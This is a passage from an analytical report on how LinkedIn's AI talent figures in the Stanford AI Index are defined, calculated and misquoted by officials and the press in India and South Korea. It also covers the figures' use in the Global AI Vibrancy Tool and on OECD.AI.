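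In India, female members are slightly more likely than male members to be AI talent. Women are still only 31% of AI talent there because they are only about 30% of Indian members. Out of 10,000 Indian members with a known gender, about 3,000 are women and 7,000 are men. At the rates in the table, about 33 of the women and 73 of the men are AI talent, so women are 31% of the AI talent.

Indian women's lead over men is small and may depend on how AI talent is defined. In the 2024 edition's data for 2023, men were ahead, at 0.45% against 0.38% for women. Women moved ahead in the following edition, when the definition changed.

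Indian men still score much higher on relative AI skill penetration, with 3.1 against 1.9 in the 2026 edition. This measure compares women and men within occupations, so it ignores how many of each work in technology. Suppose a country has 3,000 female and 7,000 male members, and that only its software engineers can be AI talent:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Software engineers | 600 | 1,050 |
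| AI talent | 30 | 63 |
| Share of members who are AI talent | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of engineers who are AI talent | 5% | 6% |
| AI skills among engineers' top 50 | 3 | 5 |

Women are 32% of AI talent here. Their AI talent concentration is higher than men's because a larger share of them are engineers, but men have higher AI skill penetration because male engineers have more AI skills among their 50 most characteristic skills. Something similar may be happening in India if the women who use LinkedIn there are especially likely to work in technology, but the Index doesn't break down members by gender and occupation.

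LinkedIn calculates skill penetration by gender in two ways, and only the second allows women to be compared with men. The first compares women with the global average for women and men with the global average for men, so both could score 1.5 even if there were a large gap between them. The second compares both with the same global average. The 2024 and 2025 editions charted the second version, so a score of 3.1 can be compared with one of 1.9.

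### How LinkedIn assigns gender

LinkedIn uses a member's stated gender if there is one. Otherwise it infers gender from the pronouns on the profile or from the first name. Inferences from names can be wrong. For example, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in Germany.

LinkedIn excludes members whose gender it can't infer. It acknowledges that some members identify as neither women nor men, but the charts have no category for them.

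It also drops whole countries where its method covers too few members. The 2026 edition lists 48 places with LinkedIn data, but seven are missing from the gender charts: Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Indonesia, Latvia, Slovenia and South Korea.

Even in the countries that remain, the excluded group of members without an assigned gender can be large. Israel's separate figures for women and men imply a combined concentration of about 2.6%, but its published overall figure is 2.1%. If both charts use the same definition of AI talent, the excluded members must account for the difference. They would make up about a fifth of Israel's members if none of them are AI talent, and more if some are.

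## How governments and the press used the figures

Officials and journalists often quote LinkedIn's figures from the AI Index without the definitions and warnings that Stanford HAI prints beside them. The best-documented examples are from India and South Korea, where Stanford HAI had warned that LinkedIn's coverage was low.

### India's hiring figure

On December 19, 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in an answer to the upper house of parliament that India leads the world in acquiring AI talent. The government's published version, Press Information Bureau's *India leading the world in AI talent acquisition* (2025), credits India with "an annual hiring rate of about 33%".

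The 33.4% in Kariuki's chart is the growth in the ratio of AI hiring to overall hiring during 2024. A hiring rate of 33% would mean that a third of India's AI workers started with a new employer within a year. If the AI hiring rate rose from 10% in 2023 to 13.3% in 2024 while overall hiring stayed the same, the chart would show growth of 33%.

The press release cites the 2025 edition but omits LinkedIn, the data year and the warning about coverage. India did have the highest growth of the 47 places with data, but the term "talent acquisition" is misleading because it suggests that India attracts AI workers from elsewhere. In the same edition, India had a net loss of 1.55 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, the second-largest loss among 48 places, after Israel.

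The claim also soon went out of date. In the 2026 edition, India ranked 34th of 46 for hiring growth in 2025, the year Vaishnaw spoke, although LinkedIn had changed its method by that edition.

In a February 2026 paper, the Press Information Bureau changed the wording to "annual hiring growth", which is more accurate, but readers would still take it for growth in the number of AI hires. The article *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention* correctly described the figure as growth relative to overall recruitment and also reported the loss of talent. The Secretariat's *India Races Ahead In AI Talent, But Public Trust Is Slipping* named LinkedIn and explained who counts as AI talent.

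### India's rank in AI skills

Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman told a business conference in July 2025 that India had recorded the highest AI skill penetration since 2016, according to Business Today's *FM Sitharaman* (2025). She cited the 2024 edition of the AI Index, which ranked India first, but the 2025 edition, published that April, ranked the United States first.

The phrase "since 2016" probably belongs to another figure in the same speech, the 263% growth in India's AI talent concentration. Global Indian's *India ranks first globally in AI skill penetration* gives the date for that growth. The reporter, rather than the minister, may have made the mistake. The skill score combines everything members added between 2015 and 2023 into one number, so it can't show that India led throughout.

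Vaishnaw was more careful in December, telling parliament only that India was among the top countries for AI skill penetration. Asianet Newsable's headline, *India ranks top in AI skill penetration, leads in talent acquisition*, put India first, although the article repeated the minister's wording. In another paper from February 2026, the Press Information Bureau used a single bullet point to accurately describe India's score of 2.5 as "relative" and "across the same set of occupations".

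Vaishnaw also said that AI talent concentration had more than tripled since 2016, which matches the 252% growth in the 2025 edition. Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025) called this a 252% surge in the "talent pool", but concentration is a share of LinkedIn members, not a number of people. If Indian membership had doubled over the same period, the number of AI workers on the site would have risen about sevenfold, partly because people who already worked in AI had joined LinkedIn.

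### South Korea's loss of AI workers

The 2025 edition gives South Korea's net AI talent migration in 2024 as −0.36 per 10,000 LinkedIn members. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry used the figure in a June 2025 report on the loss of skilled workers. Asia Business Daily's *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens* gave the unit as "per 10,000 people" and reported that Korea ranked 35th of the 38 OECD countries.

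Changing the unit from LinkedIn members to inhabitants greatly increases the implied loss. If Korea had 4 million LinkedIn members and 50 million inhabitants, a net loss of 0.36 per 10,000 members would be 144 people, while the same rate per 10,000 inhabitants would be 1,800.

The rank is also uncertain. Kariuki's chart includes only 35 of the 38 OECD members, because it has no data for Japan, Colombia or Slovakia. Korea comes 32nd, ahead of only Turkey, Hungary and Israel. It would be 35th of 38 only if all three missing countries ranked above it. *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), repeats the ranking, giving Korea the fourth-highest outflow among 38 countries.

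In February 2026, Asia Business Daily gave the loss as 0.36 people per 100,000 instead of per 10,000, which made the rate ten times too small. The newspaper had used the right unit two years earlier, in *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report*, when the figure was −0.3, and The Korea Times (2025) used it for the 2025 edition.

Both newspapers described Korea's outflow as growing. If they compared −0.3 from the 2024 edition with −0.36 from the 2025 edition, the increase may not be real, because LinkedIn changed its definition of AI talent between the two. The published rates for Luxembourg and the United States more than doubled between those editions, while Korea's outflow rate grew by only a fifth. With a constant definition, Korea's outflow might have shrunk.

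The basic claim that Korea loses more AI workers than it gains has better support. The Bank of Korea found a net outflow in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, and about 11,000 Korean AI professionals working abroad in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). But the bank's study, *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (2025), also used LinkedIn-based profiles. It covers about 1.1 million people with work experience in Korea and counts anyone with at least one AI skill as an AI worker. The study adds a longer history and headcounts, but it would miss many of the same people that the Index misses.

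### AI skills among Indian women

In May 2026, IANS's *Women in India top AI-related skills globally, higher than US* reported that Indian women scored 1.9 "on learning AI-related skills", up from 1.61 a year earlier. It gave 1.71 for the United States, 0.97 for Canada and 0.90 for the United Kingdom, and credited the 2026 AI Index.

The 2025 edition gave Indian women 1.91, so there was no improvement. The other three scores match the 2025 edition to two decimal places. The overall US score fell sharply between the two editions, so an identical score for American women would be surprising. IANS probably took the comparison from the 2025 chart.

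Indian women did rank first among women in the 15 countries on that chart. But the score is based on the skills people list on their profiles, not on how much they are learning. Indian men also scored higher than Indian women in both editions.

Some of the confusion starts in the Index itself. Kariuki says a score of 1.5 for women means they are 1.5 times more likely to list AI skills than the average member, but the method doesn't measure that. A journalist could repeat this explanation accurately and still mislead readers.

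### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI also uses LinkedIn data in its own country ranking, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which scores 36 countries on their AI activity. The 2024 release has 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars" (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). Five of the indicators come from LinkedIn data and together make up about 10.5% of the total score.

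| LinkedIn indicator | Pillar | Share of pillar | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI hiring rate | Economy | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| AI talent concentration | Economy | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Net AI talent migration | Economy | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Relative AI skill penetration | Economy | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gender equality in AI talent concentration | Diversity | 100% | 2.9% |

The tool scores each indicator from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, with the rest in between in proportion to their values. Four senior members of the Index team proposed weights for the indicators, and the tool uses the median. They gave the four LinkedIn indicators in the Economy pillar less weight because these covered only about 69% of the countries.

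Countries without data for an indicator receive the median value. This can make a weak AI workforce look stronger than it is and a strong one look weaker. Mainland China is missing from the LinkedIn charts in the 2024 edition, so its LinkedIn scores were presumably medians.

This could have affected the tool's separate ranking for economic competitiveness, where LinkedIn indicators make up a third of the score. China came second with 27.09 and Luxembourg third with 26.25. If China's LinkedIn scores had averaged 3 points lower on a 100-point scale, Luxembourg would have come second.

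Fattorini and colleagues call Luxembourg's third place "a remarkable achievement for a smaller nation" and attribute it to the country's hiring, talent concentration and migration. Luxembourg had the highest migration rate in the 2024 edition, so it should have received the full 9.5 points for that indicator, over a third of its score. But a few hundred arrivals may produce such a rate, so the ranking isn't good evidence that Luxembourg has one of the world's largest AI economies.

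The United Arab Emirates came fifth in the overall ranking, only 0.18 points ahead of France. Fattorini and colleagues attribute this partly to its migration and gender balance, two LinkedIn indicators that together are worth up to 5 points. A small change in either could have put France ahead.

The gender indicator divides the lower of women's and men's AI talent concentrations by the higher, so a country with hardly any AI workers could get a perfect score if the two concentrations were equal. With the 2025 edition's figures, the United Arab Emirates would get 0.93 (0.55% of women and 0.59% of men) and Israel 0.56 (1.60% and 2.88%), even though an Israeli woman on LinkedIn is almost three times as likely as an Emirati woman to be AI talent.

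Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the weights can significantly move countries in the middle of the ranking. Users can change the weights, including setting those of the LinkedIn indicators to zero to see which countries move.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. According to the study site AffairsCloud, the new version has seven pillars, including a separate one for talent, so the weights in the table may no longer apply.

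Lokmat Times reported that India had risen four places in a year to third, which would put it seventh for 2023. But the 2024 release had ranked India fourth for that year. Stanford HAI seems to have recalculated the 2023 ranking since then. In the rankings as first published, India rose only one place.

Vaishnaw presented India's top-three ranking as further evidence of its strength, alongside the hiring and skills figures. In the 2024 release, those figures were inputs to the ranking, so they aren't separate evidence.

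### LinkedIn data on OECD.AI

The OECD publishes its own set of LinkedIn charts on OECD.AI. Its *Live data* page credits LinkedIn in the heading for these charts, and the methodological note includes a warning about coverage in India. But several definitions differ from those in the Index:

| Measure | OECD.AI | AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent | Members in an AI job | Members with two AI engineering skills, or an AI job now or in the past (2026 edition) |
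| Relative AI hiring | 1.0 means AI hiring and overall hiring grew equally | 0% means they grew equally |
| Women's AI skill penetration | Compared with women worldwide | Compared with all members worldwide (2025 edition) |
| Women's share of AI talent | 26.7% in 2023, up from 24.9% in 2016 | 30.5% in 2024, little changed since 2016 |

Comparing the 2023 share of women from OECD.AI with the 2024 share from the Index would give a rise of almost four percentage points in a year, but neither source shows such a rise.

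OECD.AI also has charts that recent editions of the Index lack, including skill penetration by industry and the jobs people held before moving into AI. In Spain, for example, 39% of moves into AI research came from software engineering, according to *LinkedIn data*.

### LinkedIn's interests and outside checks

LinkedIn sells recruiting tools, job advertisements and online courses, and its owner, Microsoft, sells AI products. News that employers want AI skills is good for these businesses. It also gives members a reason to add AI skills to their profiles, which can raise the figures. LinkedIn's first AI literacy skills list included GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product.

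This doesn't show that LinkedIn slants the data. The 2026 edition would do little to promote the company, since median growth in relative AI hiring fell by more than half. The greater problem is that LinkedIn both holds the profiles and decides who counts as AI talent. According to ThePrint (2026), the Index describes itself as the most comprehensive independent picture of AI. Stanford HAI is independent of LinkedIn but relies on it for these measures.

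Stanford HAI publishes the data behind each edition's charts, so anyone can check a quoted number, its unit and its year. Most of the mistakes described above would have been easy to catch this way. But outsiders don't have membership counts or individual profiles, so they can't work out how many people left Korea, or whether India would still rank first under a stricter definition of AI talent.

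Researchers with access to individual profiles can apply their own definition of an AI worker, as the Bank of Korea did. Other research on migration can also help check the direction of LinkedIn's figures. *Talent In, Talent Out*, by the European think tank interface, found that people trained in India make up a growing share of AI talent across major destination countries. This fits with the net loss of AI workers that LinkedIn's data shows for India, but doesn't confirm the size of that loss.
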